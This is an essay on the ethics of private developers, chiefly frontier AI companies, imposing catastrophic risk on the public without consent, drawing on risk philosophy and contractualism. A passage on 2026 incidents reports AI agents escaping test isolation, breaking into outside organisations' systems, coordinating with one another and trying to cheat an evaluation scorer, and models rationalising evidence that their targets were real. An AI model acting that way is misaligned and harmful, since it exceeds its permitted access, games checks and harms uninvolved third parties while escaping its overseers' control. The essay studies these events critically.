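# Norms for private developers whose decisions put the public at risk of catastrophe

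## What it means for a company to put the public at risk

Some private companies make decisions that could kill or injure very large numbers of people who had no say in them. Operators of gas terminals and makers of pesticides have long posed this danger on a local scale. Developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence are the leading present case, partly because some of their chief executives have said that the technology could end human life. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether such a company needs the agreement of the people it endangers, how small it must make the danger, what evidence it must produce beforehand and what it must pay afterwards. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems such as electricity or food supply, or human extinction. Laws and company policies define it more narrowly.

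Häggström (2025) gives a small-scale version of the problem in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. Three family members are in a taxi when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The family says no, as almost anyone would.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. The cases differ in three ways. The family knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model leads to disaster. The stakes in Altman's case are far larger on both sides, with a product useful to many millions of people set against eight billion lives. The driver also asked the family for permission, while Altman did not ask the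 public.

Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. The lack of permission clearly does. The unknown odds do too if, as Häggström believes, whoever creates a risk must show that it is small. It is less clear whether the larger stakes call for more restraint, because the benefits are larger too. Readers who reject the comparison will probably do so on this point.

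OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month and no catastrophe followed. That is little evidence that the release was a good decision, just as a safe landing on the far side of the canal would not have made the jump a good idea. Häggström gives an older example, the first nuclear test in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling for further work on the question. The people who ordered the test did not know, as physicists now do, that ignition was impossible.

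### Imposed risks and accepted ones

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) defines imposing a risk as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else. It borrows the philosopher Judith Thomson's term "pure risk" for a danger that never turns into harm, and argues that the people who lived under it may still have a complaint. Many philosophers go further and hold that people have a right against having risks imposed on them, though *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (Smith, 2024) notes that this right has proved very hard to define.

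In everyday talk, the word "risk" is vague. Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that in professional risk analysis it usually means the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. The taxi jump, with four people in the car, comes to 0.04 expected deaths. That number would be the same if the driver had not asked anyone, or if the four people in danger were strangers standing on the bridge.

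Definitions of risk also differ in whose losses they count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A company can manage its risks well under ISO 31000, by protecting its revenue and reputation, and still leave outsiders in danger.

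Self-driving taxis illustrate the difference between accepting a risk and having one imposed. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of experimental cars that Google was running on their streets. One couple, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been struck, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test". Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) point out that passengers in such a car have chosen to ride in it, whereas other road users can avoid the danger only by getting the cars banned. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes more generally that risks to a whole society, such as those from gas facilities, tend to be involuntary, while people have more choice about private risks such as a fatty diet.

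Workers fall somewhere between people who have agreed to a risk and people who have not. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe janitors who cleaned Amazon offices in San Francisco in March 2020 without being told that people infected with the coronavirus had used them. The janitors had agreed to the job, but not to a danger they didn't know about. Researchers at an AI company are better able to consent, because they know more about the hazards of a new model than anyone outside the company and they can resign, but they can agree to the risk only for themselves.

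### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the danger

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, begins by sorting the people concerned into three roles: those who make the decision, those who benefit, and those whom the risk could harm. One person can hold several roles. A solitary climber holds all three, and few people object on the climber's behalf.

Decisions about risk can be more troubling when the decision-maker, the beneficiary and the person at risk are not all the same. Douglas and colleagues, building on work by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, describe several such arrangements. If a company's AI system designs a surgical tool, the company makes decisions for a patient who both gains from the tool and could suffer from its faults, so the relationship is paternalistic. A regulator may decide between two other groups, one that would benefit and one that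 would be in danger. The most worrying arrangement is what economists call a negative externality, in which the decision-maker takes the benefit and somebody else bears the risk. This creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more chances when the losses fall on others.

An AI developer does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Its executives would die in a human extinction like everyone else, and the public might also benefit greatly from AI, for instance through better medicine. In that extreme case, the company and the public both bear the risk and stand to gain, but only the company decides whether to take the risk. A developer that expects its models to cure diseases can sincerely believe that it is taking a chance on everyone's behalf. In a lesser catastrophe, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals in a distant country, the executives are likely to be safe, so the risk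 is better described as a negative externality.

Sharing the danger gives the driver a reason to be careful. It does not give the driver the passengers' permission.

### What a frontier developer decides

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models are general-purpose. Because one system can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, its possible harms are hard to list in advance. Ziosi and colleagues note that most standards for managing AI risk date from a time when each system did one narrow job.

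These companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their models. In outline, a company tests a model for dangerous abilities, grades the results and commits to precautions that depend on the grade.

Several separate decisions can put people at risk, and the three roles shift from one to the next. The company decides in every case.

| Decision | Who gains | Who bears the danger |
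|---|---|---|
| Start training a model | The company, if the model turns out well | Outsiders whose computer systems the model might reach |
| Use the model internally, for tests or for work | The company | Its staff, and outsiders if the controls fail |
| Release the model to customers | The company and its customers | Customers, and anyone whom a customer or the model could harm |
| Publish the model's weights | Anyone who downloads them | Potentially everyone, since the company cannot recall the copies |
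| Continue to a more capable model, or pause | The company and future users, if it continues | Anyone whom the next model could harm |

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Weak security can therefore have much the same result as publishing the weights, except that a thief chooses when it happens. A company that underspends on security saves money, but it exposes people who had no part in that decision to attacks by whoever steals the model.

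A model can put people at risk during testing, so focusing on its release, as public argument tends to do, is too late. A company has to run a model to test it, so, as Häggström observes, the testing staff interact with it before anyone knows whether that is safe. If the model is skilled at manipulating people, those staff are the first people it could manipulate.

### Why the danger looks less remote in 2026

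The general argument for concern predates any particular incident. Häggström argues that companies may soon build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to gain power, and that these machines may pursue goals humans do not share unless someone ensures otherwise. Industry leaders have accepted much of this argument. In 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Such figures are personal judgements that are not based on any record of past cases.

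Events since then have strengthened the argument. AI agents, models that act on a computer over many steps without a person directing each one, have become much more capable. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agents could finish some tasks that would take humans weeks.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software, with their usual safeguards reduced. It meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that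 about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to cheat it.

The warning signs began during training. OpenAI dates the first stray message between agents to May 12, and one of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. The staff who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the tests and nothing to gain from the result, so this was an almost pure negative externality.

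Anthropic then searched its own records and, on July 30, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In September it added a fourth incident, from January, that it had discovered only in August. In each case the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. After further investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious.

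None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and it thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are poor evidence that AI systems seek power, but they are good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of a model it has not released, fail to notice for days or months, and leave people outside the company to deal with the result. OpenAI itself called the July attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought it might be the last such warning.

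### Why the ordinary checks fit badly

Customers, courts and experience are much of the reason companies are careful with most products, but each depends on conditions that tend to be missing when the risk is catastrophic.

Customers who dislike a danger can buy from another company, which gives a company a reason to protect its customers but much less reason to protect third parties. A buyer of AI services wants a model that works well and does not leak the buyer's data. The chance that the developer's next model, still in training, will harm people on another continent hardly affects the purchase. Even a buyer who cares about that risk cannot see inside the companies to compare developers.

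The threat of damages is supposed to protect those third parties by giving a company a reason to prevent harm it would have to pay for. This works only if the company can pay. If a disaster killed ten million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world economy produces in a year. A company that could pay only a small fraction of that sum has no financial reason to worry about the rest, and after an extinction there would be no one to sue and no court to hear the case.

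That leaves trial and error, which is how engineers made aircraft safe: something fails, investigators find the cause, and the next design is better. This works only if people survive the failures and small failures come before large ones. The incidents of 2026 are somewhat reassuring on the second condition, since both companies tightened their controls afterwards and Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed. But Anthropic also admits that other gaps in its testing probably remain, and trial and error protects the public only if the first dangerous failure resembles an earlier, milder one. Häggström argues that although no disaster has yet resulted from a failure of safety tests, no model has yet been capable enough to seriously challenge those tests, and nobody will know in advance which model will be the first to do so.

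### Moral norms, legal duties and voluntary policies

People who say that a company "should not" take some risk can mean different things. A moral norm concerns what the company owes to others, whether or not anyone can enforce it. The taxi driver would wrong the family by jumping the bridge without asking, even in a country with no traffic law and even if the car landed safely. Douglas and colleagues also distinguish wrong from harm, using the example of a reckless driver who does wrong even though he hits nobody.

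A legal duty comes from a statute, a regulator or a court, and breaking it can bring a penalty or an order to pay. Law often lags behind new technology, so a company can comply with the law and still treat people very badly. The law can also require things that morality leaves open, such as a particular form for reporting an accident.

Voluntary policies, such as safety frameworks, are rules that a company writes for itself. They can be stricter than the law and can change much faster. The company can also loosen them when they become inconvenient, unless a statute or contract makes them binding. A developer that fully follows its own framework has shown that it keeps its word. But the people in danger did not write the framework, and whether they had grounds to expect more depends on what it promised.

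## When one party may put others at risk without asking

People impose most risks on one another without any agreement or permission. Drivers do not ask pedestrians, and people who light gas stoves do not ask their neighbours. Since the 1970s philosophers have tried to explain why this is usually acceptable and what makes the exceptions wrong. Some start from the rights of the person in danger, while others ask whether whoever creates the danger could justify it to each person exposed to it. Most of them had car crashes, pollution and vaccines in mind, and their theories work less well for a risk that would kill either everyone or no one.

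### A right against risk

In *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, Martin Smith argues that playing Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour has the usual marks of a rights violation, even if the gun does not fire and the neighbour, unharmed, never learns of it. The player's enjoyment could not justify the act, however great it was. Anyone who saw it could use force to stop it, and a court could punish the player afterwards. The obvious explanation is that the neighbour has a right not to be put at risk, a right many philosophers defend.

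A right not to be put at risk could rest on the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein's view that a raised chance of harm is already a harm. On her view, if an airline lets a plane take off with a serious defect, every passenger is worse off from that moment, even if the plane lands safely. Stephen Perry has objected that a risk often reflects only our ignorance. If a toxin makes a quarter of exposed workers ill, each worker is either susceptible or not, and the 25% risk is not a further harm to any of them.

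John Oberdiek argues that the wrong in imposing a risk is the loss of autonomy. On his view, a risk is like a hidden trap, which makes a spot unsafe to step on even if nobody ever does. Kenneth Simons (2018), reviewing Oberdiek's book for Jotwell, doubts that this explains most cases. Suppose a surgeon leaves a sponge in a patient that could cause fatal bleeding at any moment, whatever the patient does. None of the patient's choices has become more dangerous than the others, but the surgeon has still seriously wronged the patient. The chance of death seems a simpler explanation of the wrong.

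*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) derives the right not to be put at risk from the ordinary right against harm and the fact that people must act on limited knowledge. Someone who aims a pistol at another person and pulls the trigger, without knowing whether it is loaded, acts wrongly even if the magazine turns out to be empty and there was never any real danger. The act is wrong because a reasonable person would have had to assume that the gun might be loaded. If this is right, a person can have a complaint even if nobody knows the true odds.

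### The paralysis problem

A right not to be put at any risk would forbid almost everything. Smith gives the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills the person next door. Driving is far more dangerous. Robert Nozick, who raised the problem in 1974, thought of rights as absolute limits and treated the right against a risk as no weaker than the right against the harm itself. According to Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a research project description, Nozick considered banning all risky actions or allowing them with compensation for any harm that followed, but neither option was entirely satisfactory.

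The most natural fix is to limit the right to risks above some probability. This permits making toast, but it also permits things it should not. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000. A player picks one revolver at random from 100,000, one of them loaded with a single bullet, and fires it at the sleeping neighbour. With six chambers in each gun, the risk is one in 600,000, so the player violates no right. But most people would think it permissible to stop the game by force.

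A probability limit also favours spreading danger thinly. Smith takes an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a polluter can dump a chemical in a pond or a river. Dumping it in the pond would expose one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand risk, while dumping it in the river would expose each of a million people to a one-in-a-million risk. If the limit lies between these two figures, only dumping in the pond would violate anyone's right, so the polluter should choose the river, even though the chance that somebody there is harmed is nearly two in three. Any company whose product reaches a very large public is in much the same position as this polluter.

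Nobody has found a principled place to set the limit on acceptable risk, and Judith Thomson thought it would always be vague. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* adds that a fixed limit takes no account of benefits. A speed that is acceptable for an ambulance may be unacceptable for a street race, even if pedestrians face the same risk. Regulators use numerical limits, but a right against being put at risk is not enough to justify them.

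McCarthy's own solution keeps the right against every risk, however small, but allows good enough reasons to override it. For example, someone who will die without a drug may take it if there is no time to ask its owner. Philosophers call this infringing a right without violating it. The strength of the right depends on the size of the harm and its probability, so the right against a tiny risk is easy to override. Dumping the chemical in the river now infringes a million rights and dumping it in the pond infringes one, so this account correctly makes the river the worse choice.

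This makes rights weak, since wanting toast is enough to override a neighbour's right. McCarthy must also explain why making toast is acceptable when the game with 100,000 revolvers is not. McCarthy's answer is that the player intends to impose a risk and the person making toast does not. Smith has a good counterexample, in which someone's toaster is broken and a third party offers to make them toast if they play a round of the game. The player only wants breakfast and has no wish to endanger anybody, but playing is hardly more acceptable than before. Companies almost never want to endanger people either, but Smith's counterexample removes that as a defence.

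Someone who overrides a right usually owes its holder something. The person who took the drug should replace it, and perhaps anyone who imposes a risk should pay for it. But it is hard to set a time for payment. If drivers owed a small sum to every person they endangered, nobody could drive without first working out thousands of debts, and the paralysis would return. If they owed money only after an accident, payment would come too late in the worst cases. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (Handfield and Pisciotta 2005) describes a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, which slightly raises the visitor's chance of an incurable cancer. A court that waits to see whether the cancer develops will be unable to compensate the visitor adequately if it does.

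### Improbable harm and abnormal harm

Smith thinks these repairs fail because they measure risk only by probability. Risk also has another ordinary sense, which depends on how much explaining the harm would need. If the neighbour died in the revolver game, nobody would ask how such a thing could have happened, because the bullet had to be somewhere and that chamber was as normal a place for it as any other. This is true however many revolvers there are. A death from making toast would prompt questions about the wiring, the smoke alarm and why nobody put the fire out. Smith proposes that people have a right against harm that would be a fairly normal result of what someone else does, so the revolver game violates the neighbour's right but making toast does not.

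The proposal also removes the incentive to spread a danger across many people so that each faces only a small risk. If it would be fairly normal for someone in a group to be harmed, then it must be fairly normal for at least one particular member to be harmed, and that person's right is at stake. If everyone in the group is in the same situation, everyone's right is at stake, so all the people who drink from the river in the ordinary way have a complaint against the polluter.

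But suppose that a high fence keeps people away from the river and that trespassers face prosecution. An injury would now need special explanation, so the polluter violates nobody's rights, even if so many people live nearby that someone will probably climb the fence and fall ill. Smith accepts this, and suggests that anyone who still thinks polluting the river is the worse choice needs some principle besides rights. That seems a large concession, because a public health official would want to know how many people will fall ill, whether or not each illness needs special explanation.

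The test is also hard to apply to anything new. People know what toasters normally do because they have used them for a century. When a technology is unfamiliar and its makers cannot fully explain why it behaves safely when it does, nobody can confidently say that a disaster would be abnormal.

### Justifying a risk to each person

According to contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A person's objection must be based on what the principle would do to them, and people cannot add their objections together. In the standard example, which Rüger (2018) gives in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, we can either cure Ann's fatal illness or spare other people a mild headache. We should cure Ann, however many people would have headaches, because none of them has an objection nearly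 as strong as hers.

Contractualists do not require anyone's actual agreement. If they did, each person would have a veto over every factory and road, and the result, in the words of *Risk Ethics*, would be "a society of stalemates". What they ask is whether a person would have good enough reason to object. (Whether the public as a body could authorise a risk is a different matter.)

Applying this to risk requires deciding when to assess people's objections. A case in *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) shows why the timing matters. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die.

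On the ex ante view, which Frick and Rahul Kumar defend, we consider each child's prospects beforehand and give an objection less weight the less likely the harm is. Rüger supposes that full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine then gives each child 8, and the second gives each child 9.99 on average. Any parent who cared only about their own child would choose the second. Doctors who chose it could tell the families of the children who died that it was the best choice for each child, given what the doctors knew.

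On the ex post view, which Scanlon originally held, we should assess a choice by how people will actually fare. Some children will almost certainly die because the second vaccine fails, and an objection to dying is stronger than any objection to losing the use of a leg. Doctors should therefore choose the first vaccine, although every family would have preferred the second.

Most people will probably side with the ex ante view about the vaccines. The view is much less plausible when the people in danger are not the people who benefit. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a lottery that will kill 800 of 8 million New Yorkers at random. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker faces only a one-in-ten-thousand risk, so Ted has by far the strongest objection beforehand, and on the ex ante view we should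 let the 800 die. Frick considers this kind of case and responds that contractualism is only part of morality, so concern for people's welfare can sometimes override it. Francis replies that a theory of welfare good enough to do this would leave little need for the ex ante view.

Under the ex ante view, a party can also benefit from not knowing who will be harmed. Frick considers a third vaccine, which works for 999,000 children and fails for 1,000 because of their genes. If doctors know who those 1,000 are, the vaccine is unacceptable, since each of them has a very strong objection to it. Rüger supposes that the doctors have tested everyone and then lost the results. Every child again has a 99.9% chance of being protected, so the same vaccine becomes acceptable, although the same 1,000 children will die of the virus. Frick allows such ignorance only when finding out would be more burdensome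 than anyone could reasonably expect. Without such a duty to investigate, a company could weaken the objections against it by not finding out whom it would harm.

Ex post contractualism has its own difficulties. It seems to forbid vaccinating 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease if the vaccine gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of death, because somebody will almost certainly die. Francis also argues that it relies on an objection that no individual has. Suppose that Bill holds one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and will die if that ticket comes up. It would be fine to let the lottery run if this were the only way to spare 99 million other people a broken finger. If 99 million people each held a ticket instead, there would be a 99% chance that one of them would die, so an ex post contractualist would stop the lottery. But each ticket-holder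 faces the same risk that Bill did, and Bill's objection was not strong enough to stop it. Michael Otsuka replies that the eventual victim will be a real person with a real objection to dying. That is true, but Francis points out that the victim's objection would then depend on how many other people held tickets.

Some philosophers have tried to combine the two views or apply each to different cases, without settling the dispute. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would discount an objection only for genuine chance in the world, not for the decision-maker's ignorance. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

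### A fair system of risks

The theories so far mostly apply to single risky acts, but people accept a good deal of danger from others because they impose similar danger in return. Hansson (2003) builds on this in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, arguing that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that exposure is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, I may drive through your town because you may drive through mine, and we are both better off than we would be in a world without cars.

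The test is a compromise between two simpler principles that *Risk Ethics* compares. Under the first, a risk is acceptable whenever its benefits outweigh it, no matter who receives them, so a company could endanger a village for the sake of customers elsewhere. Under the second, a risk is acceptable only if each exposed person gains more from that particular risk than they lose, so one resident could block a hospital's incinerator. Under Hansson's test, the resident may have to put up with the incinerator, but only as part of an arrangement that also benefits the resident and does not keep putting the dangers in the same neighbourhood.

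Whether someone gains from a system of risks depends on how broadly the system is defined. An Amish farmer who refuses modern transport gains nothing from cars. Oberdiek faces the same problem and replies that the farmer still gains from a general permission to do things about as risky and useful as driving. Simons worries that this reply allows adding up other people's benefits, which Oberdiek set out to avoid. The worry also applies to Hansson. If the system is "modern technology", nearly everyone gains from it, and nearly any new danger could count as part of it. A fair use of the test would have to compare life with and without the particular activity.

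### One in a million for everyone

Suppose an activity gives each of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 8,000. If the risks are independent, as with a pollutant that causes a rare fatal reaction in one person regardless of what happens to anyone else, the actual number would almost certainly lie between 7,600 and 8,400.

The risk might instead be shared, so that a single event has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and otherwise does no harm. Each person's chance of death is the same as before, and the expected number of deaths is again 8,000, but the actual number will be either zero or the whole population.

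| Approach | Independent risks | One shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Right against every risk | Infringes 8 billion weak rights | Infringes 8 billion weak rights |
| Right against risks above one in 500,000 | Infringes no rights | Infringes no rights |
| Right against fairly normal harm | Depends on how the deaths would come about | Depends on how the event would come about |
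| Ex ante contractualism | 8 billion very weak objections | 8 billion very weak objections |
| Ex post contractualism | About 8,000 very strong objections | 8 billion very weak objections |
| Fair system of risks | Acceptable if the exposed people gain from a fair exchange | Same test, but harder to pass |

The ex ante view does not distinguish between the cases, because each person's prospects are identical. On Rüger's scale, where a healthy life is worth 10, each person's expected loss is 0.00001. A very small benefit to everyone would outweigh that, even though in the first case about 8,000 people will die.

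On the ex post view, the independent risks are wrong unless something of comparable weight is at stake on the other side, but there is little objection to the shared one. This result is more surprising, because the view seemed to offer the most protection. Curran (2025) explains the result in *Longtermism and aggregation* with a case about AI. A philanthropist can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die, or can fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million chance that an AI disaster kills all 100 million people in a country. It would save 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

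If the 100 million risks were independent, the philanthropist could tell the ten patients that about 50 other people would have died. With one shared disaster, that would be false, because it is nearly certain that nobody in the country would have died. Each potential victim's objection is weaker as a result. Curran concludes that contractualists and others who restrict adding up claims should treat the ten patients, whether they take the ex ante or the ex post view.

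Francis disagrees. In a similar case, 100 Texans will certainly die unless we leave 8 million New Yorkers exposed to a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all of them die. Francis thinks we should protect the New Yorkers. Each New Yorker's claim is weak, but because it concerns death, Francis thinks it should count alongside the Texans' claims. Together, the New Yorkers' claims have the weight of 800 lives. Applied to the whole world, this approach gives the independent risk and the shared risk the same weight, 8,000 deaths each.

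Curran's reasoning is consistent, but the conclusion is a serious problem for the theories that lead to it. An activity could become easier to justify if its designers replaced 8,000 scattered deaths with a small chance of killing everyone. Under these theories, no objection gets stronger when others share it, so the number of people who would die matters only if the theory has a separate rule for counting them.

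Curran's case also differs because the philanthropist is deciding whether to reduce an existing danger and has to disappoint somebody either way. A company that would create a danger can usually avoid imposing the risk by not going ahead. The people who lose by that may lose only some money or a slightly better product, so even a weak objection to the risk can outweigh their objection to stopping.

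Adding up expected deaths also treats the two cases alike, unless future generations count. Curran cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, which they consider very conservative, that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 million future lives, far more than the 8,000 present ones. Many philosophers deny that people who never exist lose anything, but a person alive today has a complaint about the shared risk even if future people don't count.

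On Smith's view, the one-in-a-million figure doesn't settle either case. If extinction would require several well-understood safeguards to fail together, it would be abnormal and might violate nobody's rights, but if it is just one of the ways the activity could turn out, everybody has a complaint. Steuwer's view runs into a related difficulty if a new technology is either safe or deadly and the figure only expresses its makers' ignorance. The makers then have no genuine chance by which to discount anybody's objection. The objection has full force if the technology is deadly and none if it is safe, so they cannot know how strong it is until they find out whether the technology is deadly.

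Hansson's test better explains what is different about the shared risk, because it applies to a whole practice. A fair system that lets one company take a one-in-a-million chance with everyone's life must let others do the same. Suppose 1,000 projects a year took it. If each person's risk were independent, about 8 million people would die annually, and the public would see the deaths and demand a change. If everyone shared the same risk, probably nothing would happen for decades, but the chance of extinction within a century would be nearly 10%. Trial and error could not correct that practice. It also lacks reciprocity, since hardly anyone outside a few organisations could impose a comparable risk in return.

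### What follows for a company acting for profit

Despite these disagreements, the theories leave little room for several common defences. It is not enough that nothing went wrong, as the revolver and the empty pistol show, or that nobody wished to do harm. Profit is a poor justification for a serious risk on nearly every view. A contractualist would compare each shareholder's loss of income with another person's chance of death, and would refuse to add the shareholders' losses together. Hansson would ask how the exposed person benefits. Someone who adds up all harms and benefits would count the profit, but also the expected deaths in full.

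Steigleder holds that people have a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others, because otherwise they could hardly act at all. This paralysis problem is a good reason to let people drive and cook, but a much weaker reason to let a firm pursue one unusually dangerous project, since everyone, including the firm's owners, could live an ordinary life without it.

The theories differ when the benefits are large and go to people in desperate need. Suppose a company's product would save 5,000 patients who would otherwise certainly die, but would expose all 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. On the ex ante view, the company may go ahead, because a dying patient's objection to stopping is stronger than anyone else's objection to going ahead. On the ex post view, it may go ahead if the danger is a single event that would kill everyone, but not if the risks are independent,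 since about 8,000 people would then die to save 5,000. Francis's approach gives more weight to the 8 billion in either case. For Hansson, the answer would depend on whether the rest of the world had a fair share in the cure.

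## Who can authorise a risk to everyone

A surgeon does nothing wrong by operating on a patient who has agreed, but the same operation with the same odds is an assault if the patient has refused. Contractualists ask whether people could reasonably object to a risk, but in ordinary life it often matters more whether they agreed to it. A company that endangers the whole public cannot ask everyone, so it needs a body or procedure that could authorise the risk on the public's behalf.

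### Why medical consent does not carry over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* traces how informed consent became standard in medicine during the twentieth century. The requirement replaced the belief that the doctor knows best, and in research it was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners. It gives one person with no medical training a veto over the experts, even if many other people want the treatment to go ahead. This works because the treatment mostly affects that person. Someone who refuses to join a drug trial does not stop others from volunteering.

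When one decision affects everybody, giving each person a veto would let a single refusal stop the whole project. Contractualists avoid this by not requiring actual agreement. But without the veto, some people will bear the risk against their will. Häggström cites Hansson's view that this should not be called informed consent, because people who cannot opt out have not consented.

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, identifies differences between consent to medical treatment and consent to technology, apart from the number of people involved. Doctors and patients usually agree on the aim, health, so the patient only has to judge the means. With technology, people often dispute the aim. Opponents of third-generation mobile phone masts called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asking these people to accept or refuse the risk from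 a mast would miss much of their objection, which was that nobody needed the masts. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a fuller procedure than consent to treatment, but that each individual should have a less decisive say.

Some philosophers would give each person a say in proportion to what that person stands to lose. This is sensible for a dam, since a family whose house would be flooded has more at stake than a family in the next valley. But in a risk of extinction everyone could lose their life, so the proposal would amount to a worldwide vote in which everyone has a roughly equal say.

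Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, raises much the same problem. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong considers three kinds of consent to it. Explicit consent is the kind a patient gives, and nobody could collect it from the whole world. Implied consent is what we infer from people's behaviour, such as the dangers they already put up with. Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under suitable conditions. It is the easiest to obtain, since nobody has to ask anyone, but it may be redundant. If the conditions are fair enough to justify the decision, imagining that people consented adds nothing.

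Wong describes a proposal by David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer to replace informed consent with political legitimacy in such cases. Legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights would have to make the decision. Wong warns that the choice between this standard and explicit consent depends on one's view of democracy. People who think citizens should decide directly will find representation inadequate.

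### Elections, regulators and citizens' assemblies

Häggström also thinks that the medical idea does not fit, but argues that AI companies would still need collective consent before going ahead. That consent would have to come from elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. In August 2025 Häggström saw no such elections. The American midterms of November 2026 came a little closer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that data centres had become prominent in major races. But winning an election by opposing a data centre does not give a candidate a mandate to accept or reject a risk of extinction.

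Even an ideal election would leave some problems. Losing voters usually accept the result partly because they can try again at the next election, which a large enough catastrophe might prevent. The majority's agreement also does not mean that the minority has agreed, and few people think a majority may do whatever it likes to everyone else. Somebody given the authority to decide by an election could still make a reckless decision.

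Governments authorise most dangerous activities without a special vote. A regulator licenses a reactor, for example, under powers that a legislature gave it and can change. It can employ experts, demand evidence and refuse permission. Licensing of this kind is the most practical substitute for public consent, but it depends on officials who are not committed to the project in advance. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage. An official with that aim may sincerely believe that speed is good for the public, but is hardly a neutral judge of the danger. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a poll in which 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. This distrust makes official approval weak evidence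 that the public accepts a risk, although the government still has the legal authority to approve it.

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts and then make recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The members can learn far more than most voters do, and unlike a company's staff, they have no jobs or shares that depend on the answer. But the rest of the public did not choose them or agree to accept their verdict. Ireland left the final decision to the voters, which seems right. An assembly is less useful if a company convenes it and picks both the question and the experts.

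### What opinion surveys can show

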